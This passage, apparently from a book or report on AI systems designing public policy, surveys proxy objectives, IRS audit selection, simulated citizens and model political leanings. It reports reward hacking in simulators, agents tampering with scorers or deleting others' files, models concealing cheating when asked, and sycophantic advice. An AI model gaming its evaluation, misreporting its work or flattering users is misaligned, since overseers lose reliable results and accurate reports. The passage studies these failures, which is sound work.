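A proxy can be misleading even if its errors are random. Suppose that the true values of candidate policies follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each policy's score is its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. Half of the variance in scores is then error, so a policy's true value is, on average, half its score. If the designer scores 1,000 candidates and picks the one with the highest score, that policy will score about 4.6 on average but have a true value of only about 2.3. The best of the 1,000 will have a true value of about 3.2, but the designer cannot identify it from the scores.

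This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The score is right on average for a policy picked at random, but too high on average for the winning policy, because a search for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. A government that knows this can halve the score to get an unbiased forecast, but this doesn't change which policy wins. With errors of this kind, the winner is still the best choice given the scores, and a longer search finds better policies.

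Errors do much more damage when they have heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme values. The table compares bell-curve errors with errors of the same variance from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

| Errors | Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Bell curve | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
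| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 81 | 0.06 |

When the simulation's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy that scores highest is usually the one with the largest error, and there is little reason to expect it to be good. A longer search makes the choice worse. Bugs in a simulator can produce such large errors. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded AI systems for keeping a plane alive in an Atari game while shooting as little as possible. Some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it survived by doing nothing.

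### When optimisation breaks the proxy

In these examples, the designer chooses among policies whose errors are already set. A policy can also change the world so that the proxy stops tracking the goal. In a traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues used, the goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. Higher average speed normally means shorter commutes. But a system that controlled a few of the cars learned to stop them on the slip road so that they never joined the motorway. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars never got to work.

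Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is surprisingly hard to define. If someone rewards a system for the opposite of what they want, the results will be bad, but nobody would call the reward a proxy. A policy that turns out mediocre hasn't necessarily hacked anything either. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, deal with both difficulties by comparing everything with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy and $J(\pi,R)$ for the average true reward that policy $\pi$ earns over time. Their definition has two parts:

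- $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with $R$ across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ does worse than the base policy on the true reward: $J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$.

Under the definition, the proxy can be very wrong in situations that the base policy rarely reaches, and an optimiser may end up in those situations.

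#### The pandemic simulator

Pan and colleagues also simulated a pandemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day, an AI system received test results and could raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions on a five-stage scale. The true reward combined public health, the economy and political cost, while the proxy left out political cost. Larger neural networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. They imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but had a political cost because the public could see few signs of infection at the time.

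Whether this was a failure depends on the stated goal. The policy protected health and the economy, so a government that had promised only those two things might call it a success. It counts as reward hacking because the researchers' true reward also included political cost.

Not every flawed proxy leads to harm. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies across four simulated settings. In five cases the true reward fell as the systems became more capable, and in four of these it fell suddenly. Giving too little weight to health in the pandemic simulator did not cause such a fall. The sudden falls are a particular worry for governments, because a proxy that worked well with one AI designer could fail with a more capable one.

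Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator to test a remedy. They let the system optimise the proxy but penalised it for straying from the base policy. One version penalised unusual actions, and another penalised unusual situations, whatever actions had led to them.

| Training in the pandemic simulator | True reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −29.57 |
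| Proxy, best penalty on unusual actions | −12.20 |
| Proxy, best penalty on unusual situations | −10.24 |
| True reward | −2.65 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was far worse than keeping the base policy. Penalising unusual actions prevented the damage but brought almost no improvement, because small changes in what a policy does each day can add up to a very different epidemic. Penalising unusual situations did better, but achieved only about a fifth of the gain from training on the true reward. Even this result is somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a government could not observe in advance.

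They also proved a guarantee. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the gain in true reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. A policy that confines itself to situations and actions that made up half of the base policy's experience has $\chi^2=1$, so the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If they made up only a fifth, $\chi^2=4$ and the formula no longer guarantees any gain. For situations that never arose under the base policy, it offers no guarantee at all.

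Social Environment Design limits how much a policy can change in each round, which should help for similar reasons. However, a limit on the change in tax rates resembles the penalty on actions, which was the less useful of the two penalties in the pandemic simulator.

### Whom the tax authority audits

Audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) show how much can depend on the written objective in practice. The IRS uses largely automated methods to choose which claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, to audit. It does not record taxpayers' race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated race from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million tax returns. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

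Much of the gap was among people who claimed the credit. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues trained their own models on audits of randomly selected taxpayers. They trained one to find the returns with the largest overclaims of refundable credits, the published aim of the main IRS programme for these claimants, and the other to find the most unpaid tax from any source. Each model selected the same number of returns as the IRS did.

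| How the returns were chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the objective reversed the disparity. Eligibility for refundable credits often depends on children, so the first model tended to find parents who had wrongly claimed a child. This error was more common among Black claimants, perhaps partly because the rules stop people from claiming the child of an unmarried partner. The largest sums, however, came from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared poor enough to qualify, and these owners were disproportionately not Black.

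Prediction errors probably contributed to the racial gap in audit rates, along with the objective. A model that predicted credit overclaims perfectly would still have audited Black claimants more often, but by 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.0. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that prediction errors differed by race. For instance, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims were more likely to lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

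The IRS objective was cheaper to pursue. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Switching to total underreporting would have raised the cost of these audits almost tenfold, although it would have uncovered additional unpaid tax worth much more than the added cost. An agency with a fixed staff budget could therefore have preferred the narrower objective without wanting to target Black taxpayers.

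The IRS began to change course after the findings appeared. In May 2023, its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency was considering a broader objective. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer postal audits focused on refundable credits and said it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also began two pilots of other ways to select returns. A year later, a Treasury advisory group, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), wrote that the IRS had stopped taking a fixed number of these cases and now picked the most productive ones as returns came in. These steps address the problem but do not make total underreporting the objective.

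### Why no written objective is complete

A government can only partly prevent such problems by writing a better objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economics of contracts to explain why. An ideal contract would specify what each party should do in every possible circumstance, but no real contract does. In the paper's example, a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete promise omits exceptions that both parties intend, such as that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas and the seller need not deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

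Written objectives have gaps for several of the same reasons that contracts do. People cannot think of every circumstance, and working out what they would want in each one takes time and money. Some things that matter are impossible to measure or verify. People may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. A pension objective written today might not cover a future epidemic, a new kind of employment or a medical advance that adds ten years to people's lives.

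Contracts can have gaps and still work because courts and shared customs fill them. A judge would read a contract for peas as excluding rotten ones. An AI that designs policy by maximising a formula has no such help unless someone builds it in, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on systems that could use laws and norms to interpret their instructions. Today's language models contain a great deal of information about both, so they may detect when a formula has absurd consequences. But an AI that is free to correct the formula could also depart from it for other reasons, and officials would need some way to check which it had done.

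Gaps in what an evaluation measures matter most when a policy has to divide limited resources. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, proved a version of an older result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. When an AI system with limited resources responds to an evaluation that covers only some dimensions of quality, the unmeasured dimensions tend to get too few resources.

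Suppose a hospital budget is divided between shorter waits, which the objective measures, and kinder care, which it does not. If both matter equally and the benefit from each grows with the square root of the money spent on it, the best division is half and half. A designer that gives equal weight to the measured score and to the government's real goals spends 80% on waits and 20% on care, which reduces the total benefit by about 5%. A designer that responds only to the score spends everything on waits, which reduces the total benefit by about 29%. Some distortion is unavoidable under the theorem's assumptions, but the loss may be small if the designer also cares about the government's real goals.

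### Citizens who change when the rules do

Even with a perfect objective, a designer must forecast what each policy will do. In the economy of three earners, total income is 18.9 at a tax rate of 10%. If the designer expects income to stay at 18.9 whatever the rate, it will choose 100% to raise the most revenue. Everyone will then stop working, so the tax will raise nothing.

Economists had been estimating from past data how people responded to policy, then using the estimates to predict the effects of new policies. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect, so a new policy can change the relationship economists had estimated, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. For example, families may save most of a surprise tax rebate, but spend it in advance if they expect one every year.

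The AI Economist's simulated workers adapt to each tax schedule instead of repeating a pattern from past data, which seems to avoid the problem. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) present this as an advantage over methods that have no data on untried policies. Tacchetti and colleagues agree that simulations can supply such data, but add that the results are only as good as the model that produces them.

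A simulation with adaptive agents doesn't have to assume what people will do under a policy, but it does have to assume what they want and how they learn. If $e$ is the elasticity from Saez's formula, the flat tax rate that raises the most revenue is $1/(1+e)$. Simulated workers with $e=3$ would lead a designer to choose a rate of 25%. If real workers had $e=0.25$, the revenue-maximising rate would be 80%. Both groups adapt fully to every tax rate, so adaptation wouldn't reveal the mistake. Adaptive agents therefore escape the Lucas critique only to the extent that their goals and responses match those of real people.

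#### A pandemic with 51 governments

Trott and colleagues designed COVID-19 policy in a simulation fitted to real data. The 50 states and Washington, D.C. each chose how strict to make their restrictions, and the federal government chose how much money to send to residents. Each government maximised a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index. Trott and colleagues set each government's weight to the value that made its real policies look as good as possible.

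The trained policies imposed strict measures earlier than the real ones and relaxed them sooner. In simulation, they led to fewer deaths and somewhat higher unemployment. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and 33 of the 51 states and districts were better off. The simulated federal government paid out $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight the simulated federal government gave to health relative to the economy, its payments rose to $4.4 trillion.

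Trott and colleagues fitted the simulation to data from 2020, so data from early 2021 provided a fair test of its forecasts. With the real policies as inputs, it explained 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. That accuracy is useful but modest for judging a 4.7% gain over the real policies, particularly because only the trained policies had been optimised in the simulation. The gain persisted when they varied how strongly restrictions affected jobs and infections, except at the extremes.

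Those tests changed the numbers in the model but not its structure. Infections never crossed state lines, and a given level of restrictions always had the same effect on the spread of disease, however weary people had become. Only the governments adapted, while the public's response was a line fitted to past data, the kind of relationship Lucas warned about. Trott and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say they do not endorse using the policies in practice.

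### Do simulated citizens behave like people?

Language models might make better simulated citizens because they have learned from so much human writing, but the evidence is mixed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews studies in which models given a person's age, politics and other traits reproduced how social groups answered surveys, including one on the 2020 US election. Other studies it cites found that models exaggerate stereotypes, vary their answers too little and drift towards average opinions. In economic games, models often recognise fairness, but they also tend to act more like the rational agents of textbooks than people do.

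Hoshino and colleagues tested this difference on rules like those that assign pupils to schools. Under a common rule called deferred acceptance, pupils apply to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest. Those it rejects apply to their next choice, and this repeats until there are no new applications. Pupils can't gain by misreporting their preferences, yet people in laboratory experiments often do so because they misunderstand or distrust the rule. The language models reported truthfully at substantially higher rates. A government that tested a school-choice rule on simulated parents like these would probably overestimate how honestly real parents would rank schools.

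Realistic conversation is not good evidence of realistic behaviour either. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies of simulated people, 15 of which judged the simulation only by whether the behaviour looked plausible. The paper instead compares simulated debates about AI policy with what happened or with experts' assessments. Letting the agents talk for many rounds did not consistently improve their predictions of who would gain or lose from a policy.

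They also examined why agents took up each other's proposals. They replayed 121 proposals that agents had accepted, and changed what the agent on the receiving end saw:

| What the agent saw | Share that took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full argument | 35.5% |
| Only the name of the action, as an available option | 40.5% |

The arguments therefore had no more effect than mentioning the option. In a simulated consultation, a policy could appear to gain support just because it was listed as an option. Le and colleagues mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, and their agents represented companies and other organisations more often than ordinary citizens. Newer models may do better, but a government would have to check this against real behaviour for the policy in question.

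Simulated behaviour is hard to check because people may act differently under a new rule than under any that researchers have observed. Tacchetti and colleagues call it a paradox that a designer needs good models of people to find a good rule, but needs data from people living under that rule to build the models. Collecting new data repeatedly was practical for HCMD-zero because a game takes minutes, but a pension reform may take decades to show its effects.

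### People who know that the designer is watching

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that real data can also mislead, because people who know their behaviour will help to train a mechanism may act differently to influence the result. A mechanism such as an auction can therefore give people every reason to be honest once it is in force and still be a bad one, because they misled the designer beforehand.

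Suppose the government of the three earners plans to set the tax rate that raises the most revenue and then share out the money. It knows that total income is 21 without a tax, and runs a one-year trial at 20% to see how people respond. If everyone behaves normally, income falls to 16.8, and the designer correctly recommends a rate of 50%.

Now suppose the richest earner represents an organised group whose members agree to work less during the trial and earn 8 instead of 12.8. Total income falls to 12. The designer greatly overestimates how strongly people respond to taxes and recommends a rate of about 29%.

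| Utility per year | Honest trial | Distorted trial |
|---|---|---|
| Richest, during the trial | 6.24 | 5.20 |
| Richest, under the new tax | 3.75 | 5.52 |
| Poorest, under the new tax | 1.88 | 1.68 |

The group recovers its sacrifice within the first year of the new tax and profits every year after, while the poorest lose. One person in a large population could not do this alone, so the danger comes mainly from groups that can coordinate, such as an industry or a profession. Choosing trial participants at random would make coordination harder. Collecting data after the launch would also help, because the group would have to continue working less to preserve the false impression.

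### Honest mistakes and hidden aims

All of these failures can happen to an honest government, so a dishonest one can use them as an excuse. A minister who wants to protect business owners from tax audits could tell the AI designer to look for credit overclaims, and point out that each of those audits costs $23 instead of $370. The audit rates would be the same as those of an agency that chose the objective to save money. If critics noticed the pattern, he could call it an unforeseen effect of a reasonable proxy. He could just as easily blame a faulty simulator, and an AI designer with a hidden aim could leave much the same evidence.

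Software does not reliably pick out bad policies either. Pan and colleagues built simple detectors that compared a policy with a trusted one. On the pandemic policies, the best of three detectors ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time. The worst did so 45% of the time, slightly below chance, and no detector did well on every task. All of them looked only for unusual behaviour, which can result from either an honest mistake or a concealed aim.

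Records from before the decision are more informative. If officials wrote down which objectives they considered, what they expected each to do and why they rejected the others, investigators could see whether the minister knew whom his choice would spare. What officials do after someone discovers the problem is weaker evidence, since a dishonest official may correct a policy once people are watching. A long run of errors that all favour the same group is a reason to investigate but not enough to show intent, since the IRS produced a lopsided pattern year after year with a system that did not record race.

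## Can the AI designer have aims of its own?

A lopsided policy can also come from the AI designer, if its proposals consistently lean in a direction that the written objective does not explain. Here, "aim" means only such a leaning, which the designer can have without being aware of it or having a plan.

The likelihood that an AI designer has a leaning of its own depends on how developers built it. *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025) uses a simulated government that controls two settings for income tax, two for a tax on assets, and one for public spending as a share of output. Its only objective is GDP growth. A planner trained from scratch in this way can exploit flaws in its simulation, but it has learned nothing about politics from outside that simulation. If it favours pensioners over tenants, the cause is its objective, the simulation or the training method.

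A general-purpose language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about politics and economics, and its developers have then trained it to give answers that people rate highly. *TaxAgent* (2025) tells such a model in a prompt that it is a tax planner, lists last month's incomes and wealth, and asks it for rates in seven brackets. Anything the model learned about taxes in training can influence the rates it sets.

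The policy could then be skewed by the model's political leanings, its tendency to agree with the user, a habit of gaming its evaluation, or tampering by whoever built or supplied it.

### Leanings that fill the gaps

Suppose a minister asks for a "fair" flat tax in the economy of three earners. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian functions all have defenders, and they lead to rates of 0, 0.28 and 0.46. The instruction allows any of the three rates, so the outcome depends on which notion of fairness the model has learned.

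In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) measured what a model favours when nobody tells it what to value. GPT-4o mini played a minister or central banker and scored proposals from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). The proposals covered stimulus, monetary policy, trade, taxation and regulation. Each came with forecasts for seven outcomes, and varying each forecast between a high and a low value produced 640 scenarios. The model scored each scenario 100 times.

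| Forecast switched from low to high | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Inequality | −14.3 |
| Financial instability | −12.7 |
| Public debt | −9.0 |
| Inflation | −7.1 |
| Economic growth | +2.9 |

Chupilkin concludes that the model leans left, but the size of each effect depends on how far apart the high and low forecasts were. They differed by 4 Gini points for inequality and only 1.5 percentage points for growth. Switching between the two forecasts changed the score about five times as much for inequality as for growth. Per point, inequality moved the score by 3.6 and growth by 2.0, which is less than a twofold difference. There is no natural way to equate a Gini point with a percentage point of growth, and neither comparison settles how left-wing the model is. The pattern did recur in four other models that scored the stimulus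 proposals. Unemployment had the largest effect on all of them, and growth had the smallest or second-smallest.

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Each model did this six times per country. The prompt gave the size of the budget and the country's main problems, and left the priorities to the model. On average, the models gave pensions 14–15% of the budget, compared with 40–45% in real European budgets, and housing 8–9%, compared with about 2%.

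Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The real shares cover pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, which make up nearly the whole reference budget, whereas the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment. The prompts also mentioned housing problems in both countries. Existing budgets are not necessarily right, either.

The differences between the models are harder to explain away, because all four received the same prompt. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% of the $390 billion budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion. A government that adopted such proposals unchanged would be deciding how much to spend on pensions when it chose an AI supplier.

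Language models favour equality in some allocation problems but not in others. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that most models preferred equal splits in simple games about dividing a sum of money. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models mostly chose efficient allocations, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, even if some people received far more than others. Human respondents did not share this preference. The two results may be compatible, because an equal split of money is also efficient, whereas equality conflicted with efficiency in all but one of the second study's problems.

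Models also judge fairness differently from people. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that most models were more likely than people to call a division fair when nobody preferred another person's share, and less likely under every other standard tested. A ministry that asks for a fair rule may therefore get one its citizens consider unfair.

A written objective leaves less room for such leanings. Even with one, the tax planner that Karten and colleagues tested set lower rates than the Saez benchmark in every bracket. The lower rates kept people working but reduced redistribution. Chupilkin reported the opposite leaning. The planner's low rates could reflect a preference for low taxes, but an incomplete search would explain them equally well.

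### A town that changed with its model

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulated town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked, ran businesses, set prices and bought food, but the town had no government for them to run.

Money tended to stay with whoever received it. When twelve times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages barely moved and owners changed only 0.3% of their prices. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. About 13 days later, 96.7% of the money was still unspent, whereas human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

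In the test most relevant to policy design, Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B, the model that made the agents' decisions, with gpt-oss-20b and compared nine matched pairs of runs. The Gini coefficient rose by 5.8%, median wealth fell by 22.9%, and 62% more agents moved between wealth groups. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy.

Some of this may reflect skill rather than disposition, because the replacement model failed more than twice as often when it tried to carry out economic actions. The experiment also doesn't show whether a different model would write different rules. But changing only the model can change a simulated economy a good deal, so a government that tests policies on simulated citizens should repeat the test with another model.

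### Telling the minister what he wants to hear

People tend to like answers that agree with them, and developers train models partly on people's ratings. Researchers call the resulting habit of agreeing with users sycophancy. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make sycophancy worse, and that training models to follow instructions can also make it worse on political questions.

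A model can adapt to a user who has expressed no opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news reports on 450 American policy disputes, each with evidence for both sides, and asked for commentary. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right). When the prompt only described the user's political group, all 13 models shifted towards the views they associated with that group. The gap between the shifts for right-wing and left-wing users was 4.0 points in Mistral Small 3.2 and 15.8 points in Kimi K2.5.

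These shifts can be hard to notice. The judges found that 18% of replies treated one position as the only defensible one when the model had no information about the user, compared with 30% when it was told the user's group and 38% when the user gave an opinion. The models most affected by a group label were often among the least affected by an opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's stated opinion, so a test that used only stated opinions would have missed its sycophancy. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because human raters agreed only moderately with the judges.

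Newer models differ in how they treat a user's views. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models pick a side on each of 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy. Then, in new conversations, a user leaned toward one side and asked for help thinking the question through.

| Model | Usual response on public policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B, Qwen3.8-27B | Followed the user's lean |
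| Grok 4.6 | Moved towards the side it had picked |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Muse Glimmer 30B | Gave no verdict in about 88% of replies |

When the two models that usually gave no verdict had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

Across all topics, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when they had picked the opposite side, and in 16% when they had picked the user's side. In 85% of the critical replies, they did not mention having a view of their own.

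When a designer defers to an honest minister, it confirms ideas that it could have tested for him. A misaligned minister can benefit from this deference. If the designer knows which party he belongs to, he can ask for a "balanced" housing policy and may get one that suits his backers, with nothing incriminating in the written objective. This is a conjecture, since Fu and Pradhan and their colleagues studied commentary and advice, not the design of rules.

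In another test, Pradhan and colleagues asked the models for the best argument for a given side. All six argued it at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of the side they had picked. As a precaution, a ministry could therefore ask for the best case for each of several tax schedules instead of a recommendation, and leave names and parties out of the prompt.

### Scoring well without doing the job

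*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes both sycophancy and the gaming of tests to training that rewards a simplified score instead of what people want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many by exploiting an objective, and argues that general-purpose models can make the problem worse.

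A policy designer's score usually comes from a simulator. If the designer can run code, it may be able to change the simulator as well as the policy. The search for hospital rules could already edit formulas in the simulator that determined how staff behaved.

Current agents vary widely in how often they cheat. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tests 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% of runs by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven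 lowest rates.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar behaviour. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and warns that a model can appear to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A minister who reads only the designer's summary of a policy search might therefore never learn that the designer had cheated.

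Gray Swan measured cheating on ordinary tasks, and AISI's tests of the five models covered cybersecurity, so a government cannot use either set of results to estimate how often an AI designer would cheat. A designer that edits the simulation and writes its own evaluation has plenty of opportunity to cheat, while one that can only return seven tax rates has no scorer to tamper with. The evidence does justify having the government run the final evaluation itself, on a simulator that the designer cannot change, and check the designer's summary against the results. The choice of model also matters, because Gray Swan's figures varied widely between models.

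### A leaning that somebody put there

A developer could deliberately train a bias into a model, and a supplier could add one through hidden instructions or a later update. Gunitsky's "digital praetorians" had this kind of power over autocrats, and an elected government that rents the AI that designs its policies could be vulnerable to it too.

The evidence on how much a supplier could achieve is indirect. Fu and colleagues gave five models a political persona through the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator writes and users often cannot see. The persona accounted for roughly 11–25% of the variation in the models' stances. In three of the five, it mattered more than the user's group or opinion.

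Pradhan and colleagues experimented on three models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public. They found internal activity that tracked whether the model agreed with the user and pushed it in the opposite direction, which reversed the advice in two of the three models. On a scale from −4 to +4, Qwen's average support for the side it had picked fell from +1.29 to −1.76, while a random push of the same strength had no comparable effect. The researchers were trying to understand the models rather than imitate sabotage, but whoever controls a model could evidently change its advice without changing the user's question.

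A government can make tampering easier to catch by recording the exact model and its standing instructions, then asking it the same policy questions after every update. If the government ran a model with published weights on its own computers, that would prevent unannounced updates but would not remove any existing bias.

Comparing AI designers from several suppliers also helps if their leanings differ. But models from different suppliers can share leanings, so their agreement is weak evidence that a proposal is neutral. All five models in Chupilkin's study reacted most strongly to unemployment. In Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán's study, the two models with the most similar priorities were Claude, from an American company, and DeepSeek, from a Chinese one.

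### Does it matter if people can read the rule?

The designer's aims may do little harm if it can only propose a readable rule, because officials can judge the rule on its merits and reject a bad one.

This argument works well for the flat tax. Anybody can calculate what a rate of 0.28 does to each of the three earners and compare it with every other rate, so the designer's reasons for proposing it hardly matter. The argument holds when a rule is simple and people can work out its effects and search for alternatives without the designer's help.

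It is weaker when the designer decides which alternatives people see. Suppose the minister wants to help the poorest earner, but the designer favours low taxes and offers him only rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. He picks 0.2, which gives the earner a utility of 1.44, and never learns that 0.46 would give her 1.89. Every rule he saw was readable, and every figure was accurate. He could find the omission with a spreadsheet if the tax had a single rate. But a seven-bracket schedule has 1.8 billion versions, so he would probably need a second AI designer to check it, and that one might also favour low taxes.

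A rule can also be too complex to evaluate even when each line is readable. A benefit that depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions can distinguish more than a billion types of household. A reviewer may understand each condition but have little idea of how they combine. She then has to rely on a simulation or on the designer's summary, and if the designer helped produce either, its leanings can affect her evaluation.

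The designer may also influence the people who judge the rule. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their allocations moved towards the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their own politics. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. An official who asks the designer to explain its proposal could be swayed in the same way.

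Limiting the designer to proposals is still worthwhile. The designer cannot put a bad rule into force by itself, and courts, journalists and political opponents can examine the text. But the more complex the rule, the less this protects against a biased designer.

### Looking inside the model

If people cannot evaluate a complex rule, they could try inspecting the model that wrote it. Pradhan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which side the model had picked. On the policy questions, Ministral followed its users almost perfectly, so its advice revealed very little about its own position. The probe still identified that position with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

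This shows that a leaning can be detectable inside a model even when it is not apparent in the model's advice. But the researchers knew what to look for, because they had already made the model choose a side on each question. Inspectors who did not suspect a particular leaning would not have those answers to train a probe on. The probe may also have picked up something broader, such as the model's general manner as an assistant. And a ministry that only rents access to a model usually cannot see its internal activity.

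Pradhan and colleagues faced the same limit and could probe only the three models with published weights. A supplier can inspect its own model, but a supplier that had tampered with it would have a reason to report finding nothing. So the government should still test the designer's proposals itself.

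## Can outsiders tell from a policy which goal it serves?

Outsiders who can't inspect the AI designer or question the minister can still study the policy. Economists do this for taxes with a method called inverse optimal taxation. Optimal taxation normally means choosing a social welfare function and finding the best tax schedule for it. In the inverse method, economists take a tax schedule, assume it is the best one for some welfare function, and work out how much weight that function must give to people at each income.

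### Working backwards from a tax schedule

Saez's formula, the AI Economist's strongest rival, gives the best tax rate $T'(z)$ on the next coin that somebody with income $z$ earns. Solving it for $G(z)$, the average weight on people who earn more than $z$, gives

$$G(z) = 1 - a(z)\,e\,\frac{T'(z)}{1-T'(z)}.$$

As before, $a(z)$ describes how quickly incomes thin out above $z$, and the elasticity $e$ measures how strongly people respond to taxes. The weights average 1 over the whole population, so if $G(z)$ is 0.5, the government values an extra euro for people above $z$ half as much as a euro spread evenly over everyone.

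*Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (Bourguignon and Spadaro, 2005) explains the logic with a small reform. Suppose the government raises the tax rate in a narrow band of incomes around $z$, so that everybody who earns more pays one euro extra. People inside the band work a little less, and suppose this loses 40 cents of revenue for each euro collected from people above the band. The government then gains 60 cents for each euro it takes from them. It would make the reform if it valued a euro in their hands at less than 60 cents, and would lower the rate instead if it valued that euro at more. If the tax schedule is already the best one by the government's own values, it must value the euro at exactly 60 cents, so $G(z) = 0.6$.

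The weight turns negative when the loss exceeds one euro. The government could then cut the rate, leave high earners better off and collect more money from them. A government that knew this and kept the rate would be giving up revenue to make them poorer.

The calculation requires the distribution of earnings, the share of an extra euro that people lose to taxes and reduced benefits, and the elasticity. A household survey and a tax calculator can supply the first two. Bourguignon and Spadaro used a 1995 French survey and calculated how much of a 5,000-franc rise in yearly earnings each household would keep. The elasticity is much harder to estimate, so they tried a low value of 0.1 and a high value of 0.5, both in line with French estimates.

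| What counts as redistribution | Weights if the elasticity is 0.1 | Weights if the elasticity is 0.5 | Elasticity above which the rich get a negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income taxes and benefits | Positive | Positive, except perhaps at the very top, where data are thin | about 0.75 |
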